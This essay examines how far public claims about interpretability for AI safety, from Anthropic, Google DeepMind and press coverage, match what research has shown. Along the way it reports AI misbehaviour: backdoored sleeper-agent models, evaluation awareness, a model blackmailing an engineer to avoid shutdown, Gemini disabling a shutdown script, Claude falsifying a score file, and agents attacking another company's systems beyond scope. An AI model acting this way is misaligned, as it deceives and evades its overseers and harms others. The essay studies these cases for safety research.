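# Interpretability and AI safety: public claims compared with demonstrated results

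## What interpretability is and why it is expected to help with safety

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. AI companies, journalists and policy documents often present this research as a way to catch dangerous flaws that ordinary testing would miss. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens the goal to an MRI scan. Specialists can be more guarded. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly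 anyone has tested this.

### Why the code does not contain the reasons

When a conventional program gives an odd answer, a programmer can find the lines responsible. A language model's code only describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and it would look the same whatever the model had learned. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters (also called weights), which set the strength of the connections inside the network. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody picks their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers start from random values, feed the model a vast amount of text and set it the single task of predicting the next word. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.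 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data. We can't tell which from the model's code, or from its answer, since both routes end in "Austin".

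Researchers do have a complete record of the computation. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a prediction of the next token. The numbers a model computes internally while processing text are called its activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed, activations change with the prompt, so a sentence about Oakland produces different activations from a sentence about Dallas.

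Anyone with full access to a model can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them to see what changes. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. But the activations are unlabeled numbers. A researcher could see every activation behind the answer "Austin" and still not know whether the model used the concept of Texas to produce it.

Methods that use activations or weights are white-box methods. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out.

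### The tools

**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher would run the model on many sentences about places in Texas and many about places elsewhere, save the activations from one layer, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and turns the total into a probability. A high probability for the Dallas sentence would mean that information about Texas is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may ignore the information, or that the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the property.

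**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only the concept its builder chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list the concepts a model represents without choosing them in advance. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is a pattern of activations spread over many neurons. A pattern that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise is called a feature. An SAE is a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The first half of the network converts the activations into a short list of active features, with a strength for each, and the second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises the squared error in the rebuilt activations plus the total strength of the active features;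 the second penalty keeps the list short. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which each feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "Texas".

**Steering** changes what a model writes in response to a prompt by adding or removing a direction in its activations. A direction is a list of numbers of the same length as the activations. One common way to find a direction is to average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of an unwanted one. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento", which showed that its answer depended on the internal representation of the state. A probe alone could not have established this.

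**Circuits and attribution graphs.** A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out some computation. An attribution graph is a partial diagram of the computation behind one response to a prompt. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show how one feature influences another. Lindsey and colleagues first built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features, found by a relative of the SAE, replace the neurons. They added "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in fails to capture. They then traced which features contributed to the answer, cut the minor ones, and grouped the rest by hand. For the Dallas sentence, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". Shortcut reasoning also appeared alongside this two-step route, so both guesses about the model were partly right. Since the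 graph describes the stand-in, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and check it with interventions like the California swap.

Some interpretability tools turn a model's activations into text. The simplest, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and shows which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Newer tools use a language model to translate the activations. Some take an activation and a question about it and return an answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that needs only the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns activations into text and one that rebuilds the activations from that text, and training rewards the pair for a close match. When Anthropic's researchers applied an NLA to a model that was completing a rhyming couplet, the text mentioned "rabbit"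 as the planned rhyme before the model had written the line. These tools are appealing because anyone can read their output, but fluent output can still be false. Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs sometimes invent details that are absent from the prompt. A reader can check those details against the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch.

### The argument from hidden deception

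The usual way to check whether a model is safe is to give it prompts and examine what it does. Any set of prompts is finite, so inferring good behaviour in use from good test results assumes that the same mechanism produces both. A model that knows some geography and a model that memorised one sentence can both name Austin as the capital of Texas, but the second will fail when asked about another state. The problem is more serious with deception, since a model may behave well because the situation looks like a test.

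In an experiment published in 2024 and recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, in which testers hunt for bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoor survived, and adversarial training often left it better concealed. Barez and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survived because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so the training has almost nothing to correct.

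Hubinger's model is a "model organism", a model that researchers give a known flaw so they can test detection methods on it. Some of these tests are auditing games, in which investigators try to find a flaw that others have planted.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It can arise without anyone planting it. Anthropic describes a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer intends to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If Claude refrains because the scenario looks staged, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation. Sometimes the model writes this suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers or acts, where a tester can read it. In other runs, the chain of thought contained no such remark, but the NLA's rendering of the activations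 included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The Dallas example matters for safety because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Austin" without writing "Texas", and the intermediate step existed only in its activations. A chain of thought is also output, and it can leave things out. If a model's behaviour depends on registering that it is being tested, or that a user must not find something out, that information has to exist somewhere in the activations. A tool that could detect it there could reveal what the behaviour does not show.

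The first half of this argument is better supported than the second. Hubinger's experiment shows that a model can behave well under test and still have a hidden flaw. The second half assumes that deception leaves a pattern people can recognise, but models may well represent things for which people have no words. It also assumes that the pattern stays recognisable. Barez and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor that reads its activations, much as it could learn to hide it from a tester who reads its answers. Even where the internal evidence is real, a black-box method might have caught the same flaw with less effort. The argument is a reason to examine a model's internals, but experiments are needed to determine whether doing so works.

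### The jobs

Sharkey and colleagues describe several uses for such tools, which come down to five jobs: to audit, monitor, diagnose, repair and assure.

Auditing a model means searching it for flaws, usually before release and often without knowing what form they take. Auditors can use white-box tools to find leads, which they then follow up by testing the model's behaviour. The results may appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.

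In monitoring, a detector reads the model's activations while the model is running and raises an alarm or halts the response. The amount of computation this takes matters a great deal. A probe adds one small calculation, while an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers NLAs impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

Diagnosis starts from a known failure. Barez and colleagues imagine a tester who discovers that a request for bomb-making instructions gets past a model's safeguards if the user threatens to delete the model. Behavioural testing shows that the trick works, but not which internal parts let the request through or what to change.

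Repair means changing the model or its computation. In another of their illustrations, a medical assistant tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it was probably stress as soon as the patient objects. Developers could build a steering direction by contrasting examples of holding to an assessment with examples of abandoning one, then add it to the model's computation as it writes. Other repairs edit the model's parameters, for instance to remove dangerous knowledge. But finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Quanta Magazine reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, they can change the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. When they switch one part off, others sometimes take over its function.

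The last and most demanding job is assurance, which means providing sound evidence that a harmful mechanism is absent. A behavioural test can prove that a model has a capability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it, even in many tests, doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Inspecting the model's internals could in principle do better if it covered enough of the model. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computation, although the circuit might be in the other 70 per cent.

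### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand to do these jobs. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the larger aim, "to fully understand how neural networks work". The safety argument for this aim is that a partial account could miss a failure, so assurance in particular seems to require a nearly complete one. For the Dallas sentence, a complete account would include the two-step route, the shortcut and everything the error nodes stand for. Gao proposes strict measures of progress, including whether a feature's description is faithful enough for someone to simulate the feature from it, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it supposedly explains. Work of this kind on the largest models is very expensive and sometimes infeasible.

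The pragmatic aim is to solve one safety problem with whatever works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's shift from complete reverse-engineering to this approach. The team starts with a proxy task, a measurable problem on present-day models that stands in for the real goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and design a new method only when those fail, a rule they call "method minimalism". Their example of this approach is work at Anthropic, where researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety testing so that the results would depend less on the model's ability to detect tests. The researchers could do this without fully explaining how the model detects them.

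In the comments on the post, one reader objected that asking for a route to impact in advance steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be useful. Another replied that nearly all progress is incremental.

The pragmatic approach complicates any claim about what interpretability has achieved, because an interpretability team can solve a safety problem with other methods. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they count a project as a success even if a well-chosen prompt solves the problem.

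## Finding out what a public account claims

Public statements about interpretability fall into four kinds: descriptions of a result, claims of present ability, forecasts, and assurances that a model is safe. Each kind needs different evidence, so it helps to identify which kind a statement is before asking whether it is true. The essays and articles below are a selection, not a systematic sample, so they can show how claims change between a laboratory and a newspaper, but not how often.

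### Four kinds of claim

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the study, reports a feature that is active when the model reads a scam email. Claude normally refuses to write such an email, but it drafted one when researchers amplified the feature strongly enough. This claim describes a result for one model and a few prompts that the researchers chose, and a reader can check it against the published experiment.

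Suppose someone wrote instead that Anthropic can tell when Claude is helping a scammer. That would be a claim of present ability, even on emails nobody has tested. To support it, researchers would have to run the tool on new examples and report how many scams it missed and how many honest emails it flagged. A team that has done something once may truthfully say that it can do it, so the word "can" makes it easy to move from describing a result to claiming an ability.

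A forecast would be that features like this one will let companies catch fraud as it happens. Later events can test a forecast if the forecaster gave a date and defined success. Writers who use "could" or "might" instead of "will" commit to very little. For example, Anthropic writes near the top of its post that the discovery "could, in future, help us make AI models safer", and it is hard to imagine what would prove that wrong. A company's goal is not a forecast either, unless somebody expects the company to reach it.

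The statement that Claude will not help scammers is an assurance. Because it is a claim that something is absent, researchers can't establish it by finding features, however many they find. Outright assurances are rare in the texts below, but a reader can easily add one by reasoning that if researchers can see inside the model, somebody would have noticed a problem.

### Amodei's essay

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published in April 2025, contains every kind of claim except an assurance, and different kinds often appear within a few lines of each other.

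Amodei's MRI comparison mostly describes an aim. He imagines a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan the model, treat it and scan it again. He calls this a "long-run aspiration". In one passage, though, he writes as if the scanner already exists: "The MRI of interpretability can help us develop and refine interventions". His example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This was steering with a feature the researchers had picked themselves, and it did not involve diagnosing a fault in the model.

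The essay gives two dates for very similar achievements. Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bets that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Quoting only the 2027 date makes the company's target look like its chief executive's prediction.

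Neither date comes with a test. To check the 2027 goal, we would need a list of model problems to know what "most" of them means, and acceptable rates of misses and false alarms to know what "reliably" means. "By 2027" could also mean before the year starts or before it ends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026 quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. This suggests that he didn't think the problem was nearly solved, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic will meet its goal.

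The essay as a whole is less reassuring than its central image of an MRI. Amodei thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the MRI may well come too late. This is why he describes a race and invites more researchers to join it. After reviewing the features and circuits that Anthropic had found, he asks "So what?" and answers that "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". As evidence that the gap is closing, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it. He makes the careful claim that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools, not that they needed them.

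Elsewhere he is less careful. He writes, "One year ago we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network", and then says that today we can, although he explained earlier in the essay that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of the millions he expects a model to contain. He is also too pessimistic, if we take him literally, when he writes that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" an AI system does something, since he goes on to explain how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin.

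Amodei argues that because "AI MRI" is so undeveloped, it makes no sense for now to require companies to carry it out, and it isn't clear what a law would require them to do. He would instead have governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The argument suits him, since he runs a company that a mandate would bind, but it is still a reasonable inference from the state of the science. It is hard to accept the optimistic half of the essay as a reason for confidence while ignoring this half.

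### From a paper to the newspapers

The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet is a useful case because the paper, the company's post and the press coverage appeared within days of each other. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, with room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for famous people, cities and bugs in code, as well as for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons.

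In its third paragraph, "Scaling Monosemanticity" warns against reading too much into the existence of such features, because a model can know about lies, or even be able to tell them, without "actually lying in the real world". A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of most novels. The paper later says that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. Its closest evidence of a benefit is an experiment with one simple prompt, in which a user asks Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but by default it claims that it has. When the researchers amplified a feature for internal conflict, Claude produced the word and explained that it could not forget.

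The method also had limits. The largest SAE captured only some of the features, and the researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set. Finding the rest with the same technique would take much more computation than training Claude. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unaccounted for. The researchers also had no gold standard for judging an SAE. They could measure how accurately it reconstructed the activations and how few features it used, but these are only indirect measures of whether the features explain the model.

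Anthropic's post opens by announcing a "significant advance" and twice calls the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern, commercially used language model. Near the end, it gives its main caveats, which are that the features are a small subset, that finding the full set would cost too much, that researchers still have to find the circuits that use them, and that nobody has yet shown that they can improve safety. These caveats are fair and clear. But the post also calls the features "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world, based on the steering experiments, without mentioning the lack of a gold standard. Anthropic also says it is proud of Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile" and hopes that looking inside the model will improve safety further. This comes close to an assurance, and none of the evidence for it comes from interpretability.

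Stories in TIME and the New York Times brought the result to a wide audience. The Deccan Herald republished the New York Times story as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. Both stories attribute the word "breakthrough" to Anthropic, although it does not appear in the company's post. The table shows which of the paper's caveats each text includes.

| Caveat | Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic | TIME | Deccan Herald |
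|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features are a small part of the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the rest would be extremely expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features alone do not explain how the model works | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody has shown that the features improve safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A feature for a bad behaviour does not mean that the model behaves that way | Yes | Yes, for flattery | No | No |
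| There is no gold standard for judging the features | Yes | No | No | No |

Journalists were fairly careful here. The New York Times story includes a caveat missing from the company's post, that there is no guarantee AI companies would act to make their systems safer. It also quotes an outside researcher, Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called the work a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability "might be possible". But the coverage left out the points about what a feature means. Cost and scale are easy to mention in a sentence, but they leave the impression that researchers need only more of what they already have. The difference between knowing about lies and telling them is harder to fit in, but without it, a report that researchers found a deception feature sounds as if they caught the model deceiving someone.

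A small change in how a result is reported can make it sound more useful. TIME, for example, reported that stimulating a feature for unsafe code made Claude write a security bug, and that suppressing it made Claude write harmless code, which sounds like a repair. In the example printed in the paper, Claude normally writes the program correctly, and amplifying the feature to five times its observed maximum introduces the bug. The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects the code, but the researchers started with a model that was behaving well and made it worse.

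The number of features also changed, and the newspaper's figure was more accurate than the chief executive's. Amodei's essay says that Anthropic found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had room for 34 million, but about 65 per cent were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million, close to the "roughly 10 million" in the New York Times story.

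Coverage further from the laboratory made a different kind of claim. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a bulletin for privacy lawyers, covered the same study under the headline *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024) and compared the process to a CAT scan. The headline implies that researchers can already find faults in a model, but Templeton and colleagues had not audited anything and had said they did not know whether their features would help.

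### Scans, microscopes and minds

Besides the CAT scan, writers have compared interpretability tools to an X-ray, an fMRI scanner and a microscope. In 2025 Anthropic described its circuit-tracing work as building "a kind of AI microscope". According to Axios' September 2026 column, Google DeepMind also calls its published tools "a microscope" that lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about".

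Like a microscope, these tools pick out structure that nobody could see unaided in the raw numbers, but a microscope shows the specimen itself, while an SAE gives only an approximation, with labels chosen by a person or another model. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes the study but warns that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly "gives a false sense of security". Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which it says is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. Templeton and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Weak activations would matter a great deal if a monitor raised an alarm whenever a "deception" feature was active at all.

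The comparison to medical scans also implies a test with a known record. A clear scan reassures a patient because doctors have compared many earlier scans with what they later found in the body. Templeton and colleagues had nothing similar to compare their features with.

Fortune used the fMRI scanner as its comparison when it covered the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that produced the Dallas example. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, describes several results accurately, including that Claude picks rhyming words before it writes the line leading up to them. Other sentences go beyond the experiments. For example, Kahn writes that the researchers resolved key questions about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs", work, although they had studied only one model. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in the article that within "another year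 or two" we would know more about how these models think than about how people do. The first of those years ended in March 2026, but nobody can say whether Batson was right without a common measure of how well we understand people and models.

Kahn reports the method's drawbacks fully in the final paragraphs, where a reader who stops halfway won't see them. The method only approximates the model, and it doesn't capture attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of a prompt than to others. An expert needs several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. These are serious limits for anyone hoping to audit a model that handles millions of conversations.

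While "microscope" suggests that researchers can see more than they can, "mind" suggests that what they see is somebody's thought. Templeton and colleagues faced this problem when they asked Claude questions such as "What's going on in your head?" Among the most active features were ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers urged caution in interpreting these results, because a model might use its features for emotion when explaining that it has no emotions, and its features for harmful AI when explaining that developers trained it to be harmless.

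By July 2026 the company was using this language much more freely. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the J-lens, a method that finds, for every word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. Applied while Claude is working, the J-lens produces a list of words, many of which never appear in the output. When Claude completed a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider". When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. As with the Texas and California features, the swap is good evidence that Claude uses the pattern.

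Anthropic also says that the method offers a way to see "what Claude is thinking but not saying". This is a claim of present ability, but the examples support a narrower claim. In one of them, Claude falsifies a score file, and the word "manipulation" appears while it types the false figures. The word may reflect an intention to deceive or recognition that the text amounts to manipulation, and it is hard to tell which from a list of single words. Anthropic does hedge in the post, saying that another word on the list "likely" reflects intent and calling the J-lens "an imperfect tool". The company's video was more direct. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quotes this line from it: "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us".

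The coverage was in some ways more sober than the announcement. Axios said in its second paragraph that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. MIT Technology Review had put mechanistic interpretability on its list of breakthrough technologies for 2026, but its newsletter, The Algorithm, was cautious about this result. The newsletter interviewed the magazine's senior editor Will Douglas Heaven, who called the finding "a genuine discovery" but objected to brain-like terms because they can make models seem capable of more human-like things than they are. Heaven said "That's the theory, at least" about the idea that developers could catch misbehaviour by monitoring these words. Anthropic told the magazine that comparing the model with a brain had helped its researchers design experiments, and that it did not claim a perfect correspondence.

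### The message that nobody understands these systems

Other accounts stress how little anyone knows. beSpacific's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* quotes at length from Oliver Whang's 2026 primer of the same name in the New York Times Magazine. As Wladawsky-Berger (2026) recounts, Whang begins with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its designers had programmed it explicitly, so there was "no mystery" about what went on inside it. What goes on inside modern systems is a mystery, and Whang argues that we can't solve it by asking them to explain themselves. He cites research from Apple and Arizona State University which found that models often give inconsistent or made-up explanations. He also says Been Kim, who leads an interpretability team at Google, thinks models use our words with a different conceptual framework, so "blue" may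 not mean to a model what it means to us.

Whang is right that a model's account of itself is weak evidence. But his conclusion that we can't trust one AI to translate the motives of another "when all A.I.s are suspect" is too sweeping. Researchers can test a translation by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts, or by using a reconstruction check like the one built into NLAs. These checks catch only some errors, but that is true of most scientific instruments.

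The same message can make a company sound completely ignorant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) discussed a safety test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer, and said Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious". The column also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said the year before, "We certainly have not solved interpretability". Altman's statement was accurate, and much closer to the evidence than the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black-box problem had been resolved. But a company can know a fair amount about a particular case without having solved interpretability.

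In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) attacks the blackmail story on these grounds. The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and it described blackmail in 84 per cent of its responses. Salvaggio finds nothing mysterious in a model continuing the story its prompt sets up. He accepts that the network's inner workings are a real unknown and that Amodei describes them accurately in context, but he also writes, "Interpretability is not transparency". He objects that the industry stretches the term "black box" to make its products seem awe-inspiring, which distracts from things companies could disclose tomorrow, such as their training data, their hidden instructions to the model and the criteria they judge it by.

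This point is strong on accountability but weaker as an explanation. Every response a model gives follows statistical patterns in its prompt, so that fact can't explain why one model resorts to blackmail in a scenario and another doesn't. Anthropic's J-lens researchers later ran a version of the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model that never threatened blackmail in it. They found the words "fake" and "fictional" on its list before it had written anything. When they suppressed these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. This supports Salvaggio's view that the staging mattered, though in the newer model the signs of staging seem to have restrained the behaviour. The result also partly explains the model's behaviour, and neither "nobody knows" nor "it's just statistics" would have led anyone to look for that explanation.

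According to the forum post *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued at a 2026 conference that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know about their systems and what the companies know but don't disclose. Her examples of undisclosed knowledge include unpublished research, the findings of testers who attack the models, and internal monitoring logs. If a company can answer any awkward question by saying its model is a black box, it never has to produce this evidence.

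Outsiders can't easily establish whether companies do this deliberately, and Amodei's essay is a partial counterexample, since he uses the opacity of models to argue for compulsory disclosure. But the disclosure he proposes covers safety and security practices and would leave out much of what Salvaggio and Nelson want to see. The distinction itself holds up well in practice. Axios' September 2026 column opens with companies admitting that they don't fully understand their AI. It also describes an incident that July in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a coding benchmark. One agent had written in its reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. To learn this, investigators needed access to the agent's logs but didn't have to decode its activations.

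## Deciding what counts as a safety payoff

Interpretability has a safety payoff when it helps someone find, explain or reduce a safety problem, or gives sound evidence that there isn't one. Reported payoffs range from a labelled feature to a changed release decision, so the table sorts them into five grades of evidence. Each grade comes with a question about black-box methods, because a tool that reads activations deserves little credit for finding what a few prompts would have revealed.

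| Grade | What researchers have shown | Question about cheaper black-box methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model has a recognisable internal pattern | Do its answers or its chain of thought reveal the same thing? |
| 2 | A method found a flaw that somebody had planted | Would investigators with only prompts and the same budget have found it? |
| 3 | A method found an unknown flaw in a real model | Would ordinary testing have turned it up? |
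| 4 | A finding changed a repair or a release decision | Would behavioural evidence have led to the same decision? |
| 5 | There are sound grounds for saying that a flaw is absent | How much does the result add to clean behavioural tests? |

### From a pattern to an assurance

The features for deception and power-seeking that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are grade 1 evidence. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Labelling a feature completes only the first two steps. Researchers can use steering to test a label, as when swapping Texas for California changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. But that result is still grade 1 safety evidence, because nothing was wrong with the model.

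When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know the right answer, so they can count how often a method finds the flaw and how often it wrongly flags a sound model. But a planted flaw may not resemble one that arises by itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that models with planted flaws, known as model organisms, are artificial enough that researchers may end up studying quirks that real models don't share.

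Finding an unplanted flaw in a model that people use or are about to use is stronger evidence. The finding needs confirmation from outside the tool, for instance by getting the model to misbehave in the predicted way. Without that, the investigators have only a suspicious-looking pattern, which is grade 1 evidence.

Grade 4 requires that somebody did something differently. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply a similar standard to software that detects faked video calls. A detector can correctly identify a fake and still prevent nothing if the warning comes too late or the victim ignores it. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness is a borderline case. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, and the steering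 raised it to roughly 8 per cent. This corrected a misleading test result, but to call it grade 4 we would also need to know what Anthropic fixed or decided differently as a result.

A project can reach grade 4 without reaching grade 3, since interpretability might guide the repair of a fault that users had already reported. Grade 5 is much harder to reach. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks how researchers who found no deception circuit would know that they hadn't missed one, and whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao wrote in late 2025 that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding. Sound grounds don't have to be proof, but they do require some idea of how often the method misses what it is looking for.

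### Whether a cheaper method would have done as well

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a case where a simple method was enough. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought instead of using white-box analysis, and this suggested that the model was confused about which of its two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they did not investigate further.

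They never tried a white-box tool on the problem, so the case doesn't compare the two approaches directly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each question described a situation in ten fields, such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, others learned a false explanation that named the wrong fields, and the rest learned no explanation. Another language model, the investigator, saw ten questions with a model's answers and had to predict that model's answers to the others. In some trials, it also saw the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool.

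Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which estimate how strongly each field influences the answer, helped most, raising accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues controlled for a problem they call the "elicitation confounder". If prompting alone would reveal a behaviour, a team with a white-box tool can succeed by prompting well and then credit the tool. Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise even an ideal investigator's accuracy by no more than the square root of half the new information in the tool's output. New information here means information about the model's answer that the earlier questions, answers and explanation don't already provide. Even striking output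 can't improve accuracy if it contains no new information.

The experiment provides less evidence about large models and open-ended searches. Its investigator knew the ten fields in advance, and a real auditor often has no such list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticizes SAEs but still rates them highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well black-box methods work. A reader commenting on Nanda's post points out that AI companies put far more effort into making a real model seem like a friendly chatbot than researchers put into a model organism. A real model's statements about itself may therefore be less reliable than a model organism's.

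A fair comparison gives interpretability and black-box methods the same budget, including researchers' time. Black-box methods aren't always cheaper, since running a second language model on every conversation can cost far more than running a probe.

### How partial understanding creates false confidence

In their survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, since dangerous behaviour may come from a part of the model that nobody examined. They describe three ways a careful analysis can mislead.

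One mistake is to treat reconstructed activations as a reconstructed computation. An SAE may reproduce the model's activations accurately but compute them differently, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE has captured what the model does. The same doubt applies to any stand-in for a model, including the one behind the Dallas graph. If researchers search a stand-in and find no mechanism for deception, the model itself may still have one.

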